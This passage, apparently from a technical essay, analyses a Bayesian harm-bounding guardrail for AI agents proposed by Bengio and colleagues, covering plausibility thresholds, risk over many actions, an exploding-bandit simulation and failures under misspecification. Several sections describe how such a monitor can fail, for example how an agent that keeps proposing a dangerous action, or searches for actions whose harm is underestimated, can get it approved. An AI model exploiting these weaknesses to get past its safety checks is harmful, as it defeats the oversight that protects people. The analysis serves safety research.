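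The required values of $\alpha$ are small. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, and $\delta$ is 0.01, $\alpha$ must be below about $10^{-8}$. The plausible set could then have up to 100 million members. Under the prior Bengio suggests, $2^{-20}$ would correspond to a program of about 20 bits, and every further bit halves the limit on $\alpha$. For a program of 1,000 bits, the length of only 125 characters of text, $\alpha$ would have to be below about $10^{-303}$.

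If $\alpha$ is too large, the guarantee can be empty. With a million equally weighted hypotheses and $\alpha = 0.05$, the plausible set starts with 20 members, chosen by the system's tie-breaking rule, and the true hypothesis is almost certainly not among them. The simulation by Bengio and colleagues has 1,024 hypotheses with equal prior weights, so any $\alpha$ above 1/1,024 gives a guaranteed success probability below zero. For a 95% guarantee in that simulation, $\alpha$ must be below about 0.00005.

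Setting $\alpha$ too low never invalidates the guarantee, but it makes the guardrail consider more hypotheses and block more actions. Cohen and colleagues used $\alpha = 10^{-14}$ in a toy example with about half a million models. If those models started with equal weight, the chance of the true one ever dropping out of the set was at most about 5 in a billion. But after 1,000 steps, the probabilities that the remaining models assigned to one outcome ranged from 0.11 to 0.44.

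Data collected in advance can help, because one can apply Proposition 4.2 from a later starting point, using the posterior weights at that point as the prior weights. Cohen and colleagues note that if half the models confidently predict one outcome and half another, a single observation nearly doubles the weight of the true model. About twenty such observations would bring a weight of $2^{-20}$ close to 1. At the opposite extreme, each false model differs from the truth at only one step, a different step for each, so the weight of the truth rises slowly as the false models are ruled out one at a time. In either case, the developer still has to guess how much weight the true hypothesis has at the new starting point.

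The set can also be chosen without the guess. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, keep every hypothesis whose posterior weight is more than $\delta$ times its prior weight. The prior weights are known, so nobody has to know which hypothesis is true. They use the same martingale argument to show that the true hypothesis stays in this set at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$, even for dependent data. In the boiler example, the weight of the jammed gauge has fallen tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01. With $\delta = 0.05$ it would have to fall twentyfold to drop out, so it stays and the guardrail rejects the action.

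This works well for the problem they had in mind, estimating how many balls of each colour an urn contains, but it would work badly with a collection of all computer programs. Before any data arrive, every hypothesis is in the set. Suppose one program predicts ordinary events until the agent turns a particular valve, and a catastrophe after that. Until someone turns the valve, the data give no reason to prefer the ordinary program to this one, so it stays in the set. There is a program like this for nearly every action, so the guardrail would block nearly everything. The plausible set can exclude such programs because their weight is low compared with that of the hypotheses ranked above them, although a very small $\alpha$ would include many of them again. Excluding hypotheses for low weight can also exclude the true hypothesis, which is why $\alpha$ has to depend on the true hypothesis's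 prior weight.

### Risk over many actions

Proposition 4.5 limits the harm probability of each action separately. An agent that takes many actions, each with a small risk, can still be very likely to cause harm in the end. Bengio and colleagues give the figures for 25 actions with a harm probability of 0.1 each. The probability of harm at some point is

$$1 - (1-0.1)^{25} \approx 0.93.$$

A guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 could allow every one of these actions and be right about each of them.

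The threshold $C$ therefore has to depend on how many actions the agent will take. If the guardrail allows at most $n$ actions, the total probability of harm from them is at most $\delta + nC$. The $\delta$ covers the runs in which the true hypothesis drops out, and each allowed action adds at most $C$ in the other runs. This bound holds whether or not the risks are independent. To keep $nC$ at 0.05, the threshold has to be 0.002 for 25 actions and 0.000005 for 10,000.

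A developer could also replace the fixed threshold with a budget for the whole run. Each time the guardrail allowed an action, it would subtract from the budget the highest harm probability that any plausible hypothesis assigned to that action. It would reject any action for which this probability exceeded the remaining budget. The total probability of harm would then be at most $\delta$ plus the original budget, and the agent could use most of the budget on a few risky actions that were worth it. But even a harmless action would use up some of the budget whenever a plausible hypothesis assigned it a positive harm probability, so an agent that ran for long enough would have to stop.

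## Is the worst case a better test than the average?

The posterior average is the right estimate of harm for anyone who trusts the posterior weights. Suppose the weights are correct and a thousand heating plants face the boiler decision from earlier, each after the same week of normal readings. The gauge has jammed in about ten of them. If all thousand raise the pressure, eight of those ten boilers burst, and so do just under three boilers at the plants where one of the other two hypotheses is true. The total is 10.7 in a thousand, which matches the average harm probability of 0.0107.

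If eleven burst boilers in a thousand are too many, the obvious remedy is to lower the threshold $C$. Lowering it from 0.05 to 0.01 makes the posterior-average rule reject the action too, so wanting more caution is not by itself a reason to prefer the worst case. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that is cautious under ordinary Bayesian averaging. The agent considers a huge loss possible, although the rewards in its environment never fall below zero. After a long run of high rewards, it becomes wary of novel schemes, because even a small weight on a hypothesis that predicts the loss can outweigh anything the agent could gain from a scheme.

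The argument for the worst-case rule is that the weights may be wrong. They depend on the prior, and the prior Bengio suggests, which halves with each bit of program length, isn't designed to match how often gauges jam. If the gauge has jammed in a hundred of the thousand plants, more than 80 boilers burst, but the calculated average is still 0.011, or 11 in a thousand. This error affects the worst-case rule less because the rule uses the weight of the jammed-gauge hypothesis only to decide whether to include that hypothesis.

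### What the average guarantees

The propositions in the guardrail paper do not cover the average, but a guarantee for it follows easily from Proposition 4.2. No term in the average is negative, so the average is at least as large as the true hypothesis's own term:

$$\bar h(x) = \sum_i P(i\mid D)\,P(H=1\mid x,i,D) \;\ge\; P(i^*\mid D)\,P(H=1\mid x,i^*,D)$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the weight of the true hypothesis never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$. So with the same probability, at all times and for all $x$,

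$$P(H=1\mid x,i^*,D) \;\le\; \frac{\bar h(x)}{\delta\,P(i^*)}.$$

To keep the true harm probability below $C$, a guardrail would have to reject every action whose average harm probability is above $C\,\delta\,P(i^*)$. With the earlier boiler figures (a prior weight of 0.1 for the jammed gauge, and $\delta$ and $C$ both at 0.05), this threshold is 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000. Because the average is a sum of non-negative weighted terms, it is at least as large as its largest term. The bound is therefore never tighter than the weak bound of Proposition 4.3, which already blocked nearly every action.

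A better bound applies to a whole run. Imagine that nature draws the true hypothesis at random, using the prior weights, and that the guardrail allows at most $n$ actions, each with an average of at most $c$. Under this random draw, the average is exactly the probability of harm given the record so far, provided the hypotheses agree on how the agent chooses its actions. Each allowed action then adds at most $c$, and the total probability of harm is at most $nc$. If $R_i$ is the probability that the run causes harm when hypothesis $i$ is true, this means

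$$\sum_i P(i)\,R_i \;\le\; nc.$$

As in the argument from Doob's theorem, no term is negative, so $R_{i^*}$ is at most $nc/P(i^*)$.

With 25 actions, 1,024 hypotheses of equal prior weight and a limit of 0.05 on the total probability of harm, the average has to stay below $0.05/(25\times 1{,}024)$, or about 0.000002, for every action. The worst-case rule meets the same limit with $\delta = 0.025$, $C = 0.001$ and $\alpha$ below about 0.000024.

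Both guarantees depend on the unknown prior weight of the true hypothesis, but in different ways. In the posterior-average rule, it lowers the threshold for every action, even when all the hypotheses agree on the risk. If every hypothesis gives an action a harm probability of 0.0005, the worst-case rule allows it, but the posterior-average rule rejects it because the average is about 250 times the threshold. In the worst-case rule, the prior weight only determines how many hypotheses are considered, so the rule becomes strict where the hypotheses disagree.

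### Older rules for uncertain probabilities

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Applying it does not require knowing how likely each possibility is. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a related rule in 1989 for people who are unsure which probabilities to use. Their decision maker keeps a set of probability distributions, works out the expected value of each option under each one, and chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

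The worst-case guardrail is close to this second rule, with the plausible set as the set of distributions. But Gilboa and Schmeidler's decision maker compares the worst cases of the available actions, while the guardrail compares one action's worst-case probability of harm with a fixed threshold $C$. At $C = 0.05$, it would stop the agent from opening a relief valve if doing so had a 10% chance of scalding someone, even if leaving the valve shut was more dangerous.

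Maximin is usually criticized for ignoring how plausible the worst case is. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1975 that someone who followed it would turn down a much better job in another city if getting there required a flight, because the plane might crash. Limiting the worst case to the plausible set partly addresses this objection, since a hypothesis with too little weight has no influence. Above the cutoff, however, weight makes no difference. At $\alpha = 0.005$, the jammed-gauge hypothesis has the same effect on the decision with a weight of 1% as with a weight of 90%.

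A less familiar problem is that the result depends on how finely the collection divides up the possibilities. Suppose one hypothesis has a weight of 0.6 and gives an action a harm probability of 0.01. Another 400 hypotheses, each with a weight of 0.001, give the action a harm probability of 0.9 and differ only in irrelevant details. Their weights are too small for any of them to be in the plausible set at $\alpha = 0.01$, so the worst-case rule allows the action at a threshold of 0.05, although the average harm probability is 0.366. If a single hypothesis with a weight of 0.4 and the same harm probability replaced the 400, the rule would reject the action, even though the average would be unchanged.

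This doesn't contradict the theorem. If one of the 400 hypotheses is true and started with a similar weight, $\alpha = 0.01$ is far too high for the guarantee to apply. But a developer who doesn't know the true hypothesis's prior weight could easily set $\alpha$ too high. The developer can instead run both checks and reject an action if either rejects it. The guarantee still holds, because extra rejections cannot raise the harm probability of the actions that still pass.

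There are also rules between the average and the worst case. One family raises each harm probability $h_i$ to a power $p$, averages the results and takes the $p$-th root:

$$M_p = \Big(\sum_i P(i\mid D)\,h_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the average, and as $p$ grows it approaches the highest harm probability under any hypothesis with positive weight. For the boiler, $M_1$ is 0.011, $M_2$ is 0.080 and $M_{10}$ is 0.50, so the guardrail already rejects the action at $p = 2$ with a threshold of 0.05. The argument that gave a guarantee for the average gives one here as well. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

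$$P(H=1\mid x,i^*,D) \;\le\; \frac{M_p}{(\delta\,P(i^*))^{1/p}}.$$

With $\delta P(i^*) = 0.005$, the average has to be multiplied by 200 to give a safe limit, $M_2$ by about 14 and $M_{10}$ by only 1.7. But a higher $p$ gives improbable hypotheses more influence. At $p = 10$, a single hypothesis that has a weight of one in a trillion and predicts harm with certainty raises $M_{10}$ above 0.06 and blocks the action.

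*Youkad's workspace* logs 904 runs that combine harm estimates in other ways, including quantiles, geometric means and harmonic means. It ranks the runs by a custom score, which by itself does not show whether any of them prevented more harm. Geometric and harmonic means are never higher than the ordinary average of the same numbers, so replacing the average with either one would make a guardrail less cautious.

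### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues compared the rules in one small simulation where a computer can work out the exact posterior. The simulation is a *bandit*, a standard test problem named after the slot machine, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms and receives a random reward. This bandit has ten arms and explodes if a reward is too high.

Each of ten features is randomly present or absent in each arm, and the agent can see which ones an arm has. A hidden vector of ten 0s and 1s determines which features count. An arm's mean reward is the number of its features that count, and the actual reward is drawn from a normal distribution with this mean and variance 1. Each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible hidden vectors is one hypothesis. The agent starts with equal weights on all of them and updates the weights after every reward.

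The agent chooses arms at random but favours those it expects to give high rewards. It follows a *Boltzmann policy* at temperature 2, which makes the probability of choosing an arm proportional to $e^{r/2}$, where $r$ is the arm's expected reward. One extra unit of expected reward makes an arm about 1.65 times as likely to be chosen. The policy changes as the agent learns, so the observations are not i.i.d.

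The harm is an explosion, which occurs when a reward exceeds a limit. The limit equals the mean reward of the best arm, so each pull of that arm has a 0.5 probability of causing an explosion. The probability falls to 0.159 for an arm whose mean is 1 lower, 0.023 for one 2 lower, and 0.0013 for one 3 lower. Arms with higher mean rewards are therefore more dangerous. An episode ends after an explosion, after 25 steps, or when the guardrail rejects all ten arms.

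An example shows what a guardrail can achieve here. Suppose the arms have mean rewards of 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and both the agent and the guardrail know these means. One can then calculate the results directly:

| Rejection threshold $C$ | Mean rewards of allowed arms | Probability of explosion within 25 steps | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 1 to 4 | 0.99 | 15.5 |
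| 0.2 | 1 to 3 | 0.90 | 24.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 and 2 | 0.36 | 35.9 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.03 | 24.6 |

Without a guardrail, the agent lasts fewer than six steps on average. A threshold of 0.1 rules out the four best arms but more than doubles the agent's total reward, because the agent survives much longer. At 0.01, the agent is much safer but has only the two worst arms left.

The experiment compared four guardrails. Three of them used the worst-case rule, the product rule and the posterior-average rule. The fourth cheated by using the harm probability under the true hypothesis, which shows how well a guardrail could do if it knew the truth. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes under each guardrail for several values of $C$, and they varied $\alpha$ for the worst-case rule. They found the following:

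| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True hypothesis known | None at small $C$, moderately many at $C = 0.1$ | The standard for comparison |
| Posterior average | None at small $C$, slightly more than with the truth known at larger $C$ | Somewhat lower than with the truth known at larger $C$ |
| Worst case, $\alpha$ near 1 | Many, often early | Low |
| Worst case, middling $\alpha$ | Similar to the average | Similar to the average |
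| Worst case, $\alpha$ near 0 | Few | Low |
| Product rule | Few | Low |

The worst-case rule did about as well as the average when $\alpha$ was chosen well, and much worse when it was chosen badly.

At $\alpha = 1$, the plausible set contains only the leading hypothesis, so one early mistake about which features count can let the agent pull the best arm. When $\alpha$ is near 0, the set contains nearly all the hypotheses, and the guardrail rejects almost every arm, even at larger values of $C$. The product rule behaves much the same way because all the hypotheses start with equal weight. At the first step, the largest product therefore belongs to the most pessimistic of the 1,024, and the two rules give the same result.

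Even the guardrail that used the true harm probabilities allowed explosions at $C = 0.1$, because small risks add up over 25 pulls. The mean rewards are whole numbers, so the most dangerous arm this guardrail can allow has a harm probability of 0.023. This limits the probability of an explosion over 25 pulls to 0.44, below the 0.93 calculated earlier.

### The plausibility level that the theorem requires

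The worst-case guardrail's useful rewards seem to have come without a guarantee, because the middling values of $\alpha$ that worked well are presumably far too high for the theorem to cover. As calculated earlier, a 95% guarantee needs $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, and there is no guarantee above about 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The plausible set initially contains all 1,024 hypotheses at any $\alpha$ low enough to give a meaningful guarantee, because the prior weights are equal and even the last hypothesis in the ranking has a share of $1/1{,}024$. One hypothesis is that every feature counts, so an arm's worst-case mean reward is the number of features it has.

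One can work out the effect for the most common kind of bandit, in which five features count and the limit is 4. At $C = 0.1$, the worst-case guardrail allows an arm at the first step only if it has at most two features. Few arms do, and in about 57% of these bandits none of the ten does, so the episode ends before the agent has pulled anything. The posterior-average rule allows arms with up to four features and would end fewer than 1% of these episodes at the start. (Both figures assume that the guardrail knows the limit, which it needs in order to turn a predicted reward into a probability of harm.)

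The set shrinks as data come in, but slowly relative to an episode of 25 steps. At $\alpha = 0.00005$, a hypothesis drops out only when its weight falls below one twenty-thousandth of the running total. If it is wrong by 1 about an arm's mean reward, each pull of that arm lowers its log weight relative to the true hypothesis by half a nat on average. It then takes between 6 and 20 pulls of the arm to drop out, depending on how many other hypotheses fit the data as well as the true one. Pulls of one arm also give no information about features that arm lacks.

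With higher values of $\alpha$, the problem is instead that the agent's first few decisions depend on an arbitrary ordering of the vectors, and it may not survive them. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the set starts with ten of the 1,024 equally weighted vectors, chosen by the tie-breaking rule. Most arms look safe at first if the list begins with vectors in which few features count, and deadly if it begins with vectors in which nearly all features count.

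Part of the caution in the simulation arises because the posterior leaves out what the limit reveals about the hidden vector. The limit equals the mean reward of the best arm, so if the limit is 4 and some arm has five features, those five cannot all count. But the agent updates its weights only on the arms it pulls and the rewards it gets, so hypotheses in which all five count stay in the collection. They give that arm a harm probability of 0.84, although no arm's true harm probability can exceed 0.5.

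### How often the bound was too high

Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the highest harm probability in the plausible set was at least as high as the true one. They again ran 10,000 episodes, using an agent that chose every arm with equal probability, with no guardrail and no explosions to end an episode early. The theorem's lower bound on this frequency is $1 - \alpha/P(i^*)$, which here is $1 - 1{,}024\,\alpha$, or about 49% at $\alpha = 0.0005$.

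At large values of $\alpha$, the measured frequency was well above this limit. The bound can hold even when the true hypothesis is no longer in the plausible set, because with 1,024 hypotheses that share features, another one often gives a particular arm just as high a probability of harm.

The simulation results are consistent with the theory, as Bengio says. Since the inequality is already proven, the experiment is useful for showing how loose the bound is. The looseness suggests that a developer could set $\alpha$ much higher than the theorem permits and still get an upper limit on harm most of the time. How often that would work in another setting would have to be tested. An agent that chooses arms evenly is an easy case, and one that searches for actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates would more often find cases where the limit fails.

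### An experiment in which the prior was right

A more basic limitation of the comparison with the average is that it includes no cases where the posterior weights are wrong, which are the cases the worst-case rule is meant for. In every episode, the simulation draws the hidden vector from the same uniform distribution that the guardrails use as their prior. Apart from the information in the limit, the weights are therefore correct, as in the example of the thousand heating plants, and the average is the right estimate.

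A mistaken prior could produce such a case. Suppose the guardrail's prior gives each feature only a one-in-ten chance of counting, when about half of them do. In a bandit with a limit of 4, an arm with five features, four of which count, has a true harm probability of 0.5. Before the first pull, the average harm probability under the correct prior is 0.16, so the posterior-average rule rejects the arm at $C = 0.1$. Under the mistaken prior the average is 0.004, and the rule would allow the arm even at $C = 0.01$.

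The worst-case rule can still reject the arm under the mistaken prior. At $\alpha = 0.0001$ the true hypothesis has too little weight to be in the plausible set, but the set includes hypotheses in which three of the arm's features count. These give the arm a harm probability of 0.16, nearly as high as the true hypothesis does, so the rule rejects it at $C = 0.1$. At $\alpha = 0.001$ these hypotheses drop out too, and the worst-case rule allows the arm at $C = 0.1$, as the average does.

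An experiment with many bandits, and with priors that are wrong to different degrees, would show how much protection the worst-case rule adds at each value of $\alpha$. The code for the original simulation is public, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment, a replication of the original, or a test of the rule on a larger problem.

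## What if the true hypothesis is not among those considered?

A prior that gives the true hypothesis too little weight weakens the guarantee, but a smaller $\alpha$ can compensate unless that weight is zero. All the results so far assume *realizability*, which means that the true hypothesis is in the collection and has positive prior weight.

For the true hypothesis to be among those considered, some hypothesis in the collection must give exactly the right probability to every possible history of observations and also be right about the probability of harm. If a coin is fair, a hypothesis that gives heads a probability of 0.501 is false, even if it predicts well.

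### Where the proofs use realizability

In the i.i.d. case, the argument from Doob's theorem gives $P(i^*)\,F_{i^*} = 0$, where $P(i^*)$ is the prior weight of the true hypothesis and $F_{i^*}$ is the probability that the posterior fails to converge. If the prior weight is zero, this equation holds for any $F_{i^*}$, so the probability of failure could be anything. The harm bound also divides by the posterior weight of the true hypothesis, which would be zero too.

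In the general case, the inverse weight $W_t$ starts at $1/P(i^*)$. If the true hypothesis has zero prior weight, this is infinite, and Ville's inequality gives no limit on $W_t$. Proposition 4.4 also requires $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, which no positive $\alpha$ can then satisfy. The last step of the argument is that the true harm probability can't exceed the highest one in the plausible set, which follows only if the true hypothesis is in that set.

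The same proof does not carry over to a hypothesis that is almost true, because a hypothesis's inverse weight is certain not to rise on average only if that hypothesis generates the observations. Suppose a coin is fair and the only two hypotheses, with equal weight, put the probability of heads at 0.6 and 0.4. The inverse weight of the first starts at 2. Heads lowers it to 1.67 and tails raises it to 2.5, so after one toss it averages 2.08.

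### A fair coin and two biased hypotheses

Bengio and colleagues use a coin of this kind to show that the posterior may never settle if realizability fails (Remark B.1). The log-odds between the two biased hypotheses depend only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails:

$$\log\frac{P(0.6\mid D_t)}{P(0.4\mid D_t)} = (\text{heads}-\text{tails})\times\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}$$

Each head multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. Because the coin is fair, the number of heads minus the number of tails is a random walk with no tendency to return to zero quickly. After 10,000 tosses its standard deviation is 100, and a lead of 100 heads makes the odds about $4\times10^{17}$ to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis. With probability 1, the lead later reverses and the posterior concentrates just as strongly on the other false hypothesis. These reversals happen infinitely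 often, and the swings get larger.

Suppose an action has a harm probability of 0.001 under the 0.6 hypothesis and 0.5 under the 0.4 hypothesis. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the plausible set contains both hypotheses only while the counts of the two outcomes differ by less than 12.

| Tosses | Both in the plausible set | Only the hypothesis that calls the action safe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 46% |
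| 1,000,000 | 1% | 50% |

More data makes the guardrail less cautious here. After 10,000 tosses, its decision usually depends on a single wrong hypothesis, and chance determines which one. If the action is dangerous, an agent that keeps proposing it is certain to get it approved eventually, and a smaller $\alpha$ only delays the approval.

Giving the true hypothesis a tiny prior weight would have prevented this. If the fair-coin hypothesis had started with a weight of one in a million, its weight would typically have exceeded those of the other two within about a thousand tosses.

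### The closest hypothesis

For the i.i.d. case, Bengio and colleagues suggest a fallback without proof. If the true hypothesis is missing, one can replace it with the hypotheses that have the smallest relative entropy from the truth, and their total posterior weight should tend to 1. This is correct for a finite collection, because every other hypothesis loses posterior weight relative to the closest ones at a steady average rate. But it does not help with the coin, because the two biased hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Their total weight is 1 from the start, and the fallback gives no information about how that weight is divided between them.

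The fallback can also be misleading when one hypothesis is clearly the closest. Relative entropy averages over all observations, so it counts an error about a rare event very lightly. Suppose a sensor in the heating plant gives a high or a low reading at each step, each with probability 0.5. The agent occasionally wants to purge the boiler, which really has a 1% chance of causing an explosion. There are two hypotheses with equal prior weights:

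| | Probability of a high reading | Harm probability of the purge |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Low-risk hypothesis | 0.50 | 0.00001 |
| High-risk hypothesis | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The high-risk hypothesis is right about the purge but slightly wrong about the sensor. If a fixed policy purges the boiler once in 10,000 steps, the relative entropy from the truth is about 0.000006 nats per step for the low-risk hypothesis and 0.0002 for the high-risk one. The posterior therefore converges on the low-risk hypothesis, which understates the danger by a factor of 1,000.

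A working guardrail makes this worse. With $C = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, it rejects the purge as long as the high-risk hypothesis is in the plausible set, so no data about purges come in. Meanwhile, the sensor readings count against the high-risk hypothesis, which drops out of the set after about 23,000 readings on average. The guardrail then allows the purge, whose true probability of harm is ten times the threshold.

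An explosion would then favour the high-risk hypothesis by a factor of 1,000, or 6.9 nats. But at one purge per 10,000 steps, the first explosion takes about a million steps on average, and by then the readings have put the high-risk hypothesis 200 nats behind. Even if someone rebuilt the boiler and added the accident to the data, the guardrail would keep allowing purges.

So the fallback at best gives an upper limit on the probability of harm under the hypothesis that best predicts ordinary data. The actual probability of harm may be much higher.

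### When the posterior misses the closest hypothesis

With infinitely many hypotheses, there may be none that is closest to the truth. Suppose the true coin is fair, and the hypotheses are Poland and Hutter's series of coins that come ever closer to fair, continued endlessly but without including the fair coin. Every hypothesis then has another that is closer to the truth.

Even if a closest hypothesis exists, the posterior may not converge on it. Grünwald and Langford (2004) proved this in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* for a countable collection of classifiers, which are rules that predict a yes-or-no label. In their construction, one good classifier is wrong 20% of the time, and infinitely many bad ones are each wrong, say, 30% of the time. Every bad classifier is right on the easy examples, and on the hard ones each is right with probability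 one half, independently of the others.

With 100 examples, about 60 of them hard, some bad classifier will get all 60 right by luck, and one has to go through roughly $2^{60}$ bad classifiers to find it. The result requires a prior that falls slowly along the list, so a classifier that far down starts with a weight of about $2^{-60}$, which puts it about 60 bits behind the good classifier. But its perfect record gains it about 72 bits over the good classifier, which made around 20 mistakes, so the lucky classifier ends up with more posterior weight. With more data, another lucky one takes its place. Raising the good classifier's prior weight doesn't help in the long run, as long as it stays below 1.

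This works because the model is *misspecified*, meaning that it does not contain the truth. Under each hypothesis, errors are equally likely on every example, but a bad classifier actually makes errors only on the hard ones. If the good hypothesis had been exactly true, it would have ended up with all the weight.

The construction is artificial, but Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found similar behaviour in ordinary regression in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. They generated data in which about half the points were noisy measurements around a flat line and the rest lay exactly on it, at a single spot. Their models assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. The flat line was the best available description and had substantial prior weight, yet as data came in the posterior moved to increasingly complicated curves, which predicted badly. When they made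 the noise uniform, the problem disappeared. They leave open how often this happens with real data.

Their remedy is to learn more slowly. They raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, which they call the learning rate:

$$P_\eta(i\mid D) \propto P(i)\,P(D\mid i)^{\eta}$$

At $\eta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and at $\eta = 0$ the data have no effect. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses $\eta$ from the data, mostly by how well the resulting posterior would have predicted each observation before it arrived. In one example with 100 data points, it chose $\eta$ of about 0.4 and predicted well where the standard posterior did not.

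A guardrail could use a fixed learning rate $\eta$ below 1 without losing its guarantee. If the true hypothesis is in the collection, a rival's likelihood ratio against it, raised to the power $\eta$, still has an expected value of at most 1. The inverse weight therefore cannot rise on average, and the rest of the proof holds. This argument does not cover a learning rate chosen from the same data.

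If the true hypothesis is missing, a lower rate delays the loss of hypotheses from the plausible set but does not prevent it. At $\eta = 0.4$, both biased-coin hypotheses are in the set about 23% of the time after 10,000 tosses, up from 9%. In the boiler example, the high-risk hypothesis stays in the set for about 57,000 readings on average, up from 23,000.

Bengio and colleagues give no fallback for their main result, where observations depend on the past. The closest results are Shalizi's (2009) theorems in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, which describe what the posterior does when every hypothesis is wrong and the data are dependent. Under certain conditions, the weight concentrates on the hypotheses whose relative entropy from the truth grows most slowly over time. Some of these conditions involve both the prior and the true process, so a developer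 who doesn't know the true process can't check them. Shalizi doubts that conditions on the prior alone could guarantee convergence. Even when the conditions hold, the weight still goes to whichever hypotheses best predict the whole stream of data, as in the boiler example.

### Hypotheses with continuous parameters

Many scientific models have parameters that can take any value in a range, such as the bias of a coin or the strength of a boiler wall. The collection of hypotheses is then uncountable, and a smooth prior gives each one, including the true one, a weight of zero. This leaves the plausible set undefined, because hypotheses that all have zero weight cannot be ranked by weight.

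For such collections, Doob's theorem no longer guarantees that the posterior converges on any particular hypothesis. *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (Freedman, 1963) shows that if each observation has only finitely many possible values, the posterior converges on the truth whenever the prior gives some weight to every neighbourhood of it. With infinitely many possible values, for any wrong distribution there is a prior that meets this condition and still makes the posterior converge on that wrong distribution. This can happen because the data at any stage cover only finitely many values, so the prior's assumptions about the rest can determine where the posterior converges.

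*On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) gives fairly natural examples of these priors, in which the task is to estimate the centre of a distribution of unknown shape.

In 1965, Lorraine Schwartz found a condition that rules out such failures for i.i.d. data. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2016) presents it as the condition missing from Doob's theorem. The prior must give positive weight to the set of hypotheses within any given relative entropy of the truth, however small, and a statistical test must exist that can distinguish the truth from hypotheses outside its neighbourhood. The posterior then concentrates near the truth, even though no single hypothesis has any weight.

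For a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters, the *Bernstein–von Mises theorem* also gives the rate at which the posterior narrows. The posterior approaches a normal distribution whose width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the posterior for the probability of heads has a standard deviation of about 0.005.

The Bernstein-von Mises theorem has a version for misspecified models, but *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) notes that the resulting credible intervals can be too narrow or too wide. For example, suppose a faulty logger records every coin toss twice and the model treats the records as independent. The posterior is then too narrow by a factor of about 1.4, and a 95% credible interval contains the true bias only about 83% of the time.

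In all these results, a hypothesis counts as close to the truth if it predicts similar observations. Concentration of the posterior near the truth is therefore enough for a guardrail only if hypotheses that are close in this sense also give similar probabilities of harm.

A guarantee like Proposition 4.5 is still possible with a different set. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's rule, which compares each posterior weight with $\delta$ times the prior weight, also works with probability densities. For a coin with a uniform prior, 10,000 tosses split equally between heads and tails, and $\delta = 0.05$, the set of biases runs from about 0.481 to 0.519. With probability at least 95%, the set contains the true bias at all times. The rule still has its weakness with untried actions.

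### A hypothesis that is nearly true

Realizability can be relaxed a little, even for dependent data. Let $Q(D_t)$ be the true probability of the data, whether or not any hypothesis matches it, and let $\bar P(D_t)$ be the average probability that the hypotheses give to the data, weighted by their prior weights. For any hypothesis $j$ in the collection,

$$\frac{1}{P(j\mid D_t)} = \frac{1}{P(j)}\cdot\frac{\bar P(D_t)}{Q(D_t)}\cdot\frac{Q(D_t)}{P_j(D_t)}.$$

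The middle factor starts at 1 and cannot rise on average, whatever the truth is, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ it never reaches $1/\delta$. The last factor measures how much better the truth predicts than $j$ does. If it never exceeds some number $R$ during the run, the weight of $j$ stays above $\delta P(j)/R$. Setting $\alpha$ below this value keeps $j$ in the plausible set, and if $j$ does not understate the harm, the highest harm probability in the set is still a valid upper limit.

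In the boiler example, $R$ stays below about 3,000 over 10,000 sensor readings with probability 99.8%, so dividing $\alpha$ by 3,000 would keep the high-risk hypothesis in the set for that long. But over a million readings, $R$ grows to around $10^{87}$. The guarantee weakens gradually as the best hypothesis's error grows, but for any fixed error it weakens exponentially with the length of the run.

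### Broader collections

The most direct way to avoid missing the true hypothesis is to consider more hypotheses. Bengio suggests doing this with a prior over computer programs, following an idea that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Realizability then requires only that some program, of any length, computes the right probabilities.

However, no computer can calculate the posterior weights exactly. It would need the eventual output of every program, including those that run for an extremely long time or forever, and no general method can tell which programs will ever stop. A real system has to cut programs off after some time, and the true hypothesis may be among those it cuts off. This is likely for an agent acting in the open world, which contains other computers as powerful as the one that runs the guardrail. A hypothesis would have to repeat those computers' calculations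 to predict their outputs exactly. If it treated the outputs as random instead, it would be only an approximation.

The required $\alpha$ is already tiny if the shortest correct program is 1,000 bits long. If that program is a million bits long, which is smaller than most photo files, the required $\alpha$ falls below $10^{-301{,}000}$. An $\alpha$ that small allows a plausible set too large for any computer to check.

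### Hypotheses that leave things out

Another response is to allow hypotheses that explain only part of the data. Bengio and colleagues list finding bounds for such hypotheses as an open problem, partly because a hypothesis that explained all the data would be too large to compute with. People use similar partial explanations when they imagine what might go wrong before taking a risk.

Partial hypotheses are hard to compare if they cover different data. Suppose one hypothesis predicts 100 coin tosses and another predicts the same 100 and 900 more. Even if both are correct, the first gives its data a probability of $2^{-100}$ and the second $2^{-1000}$, so a naive comparison would favour the one that explains less.

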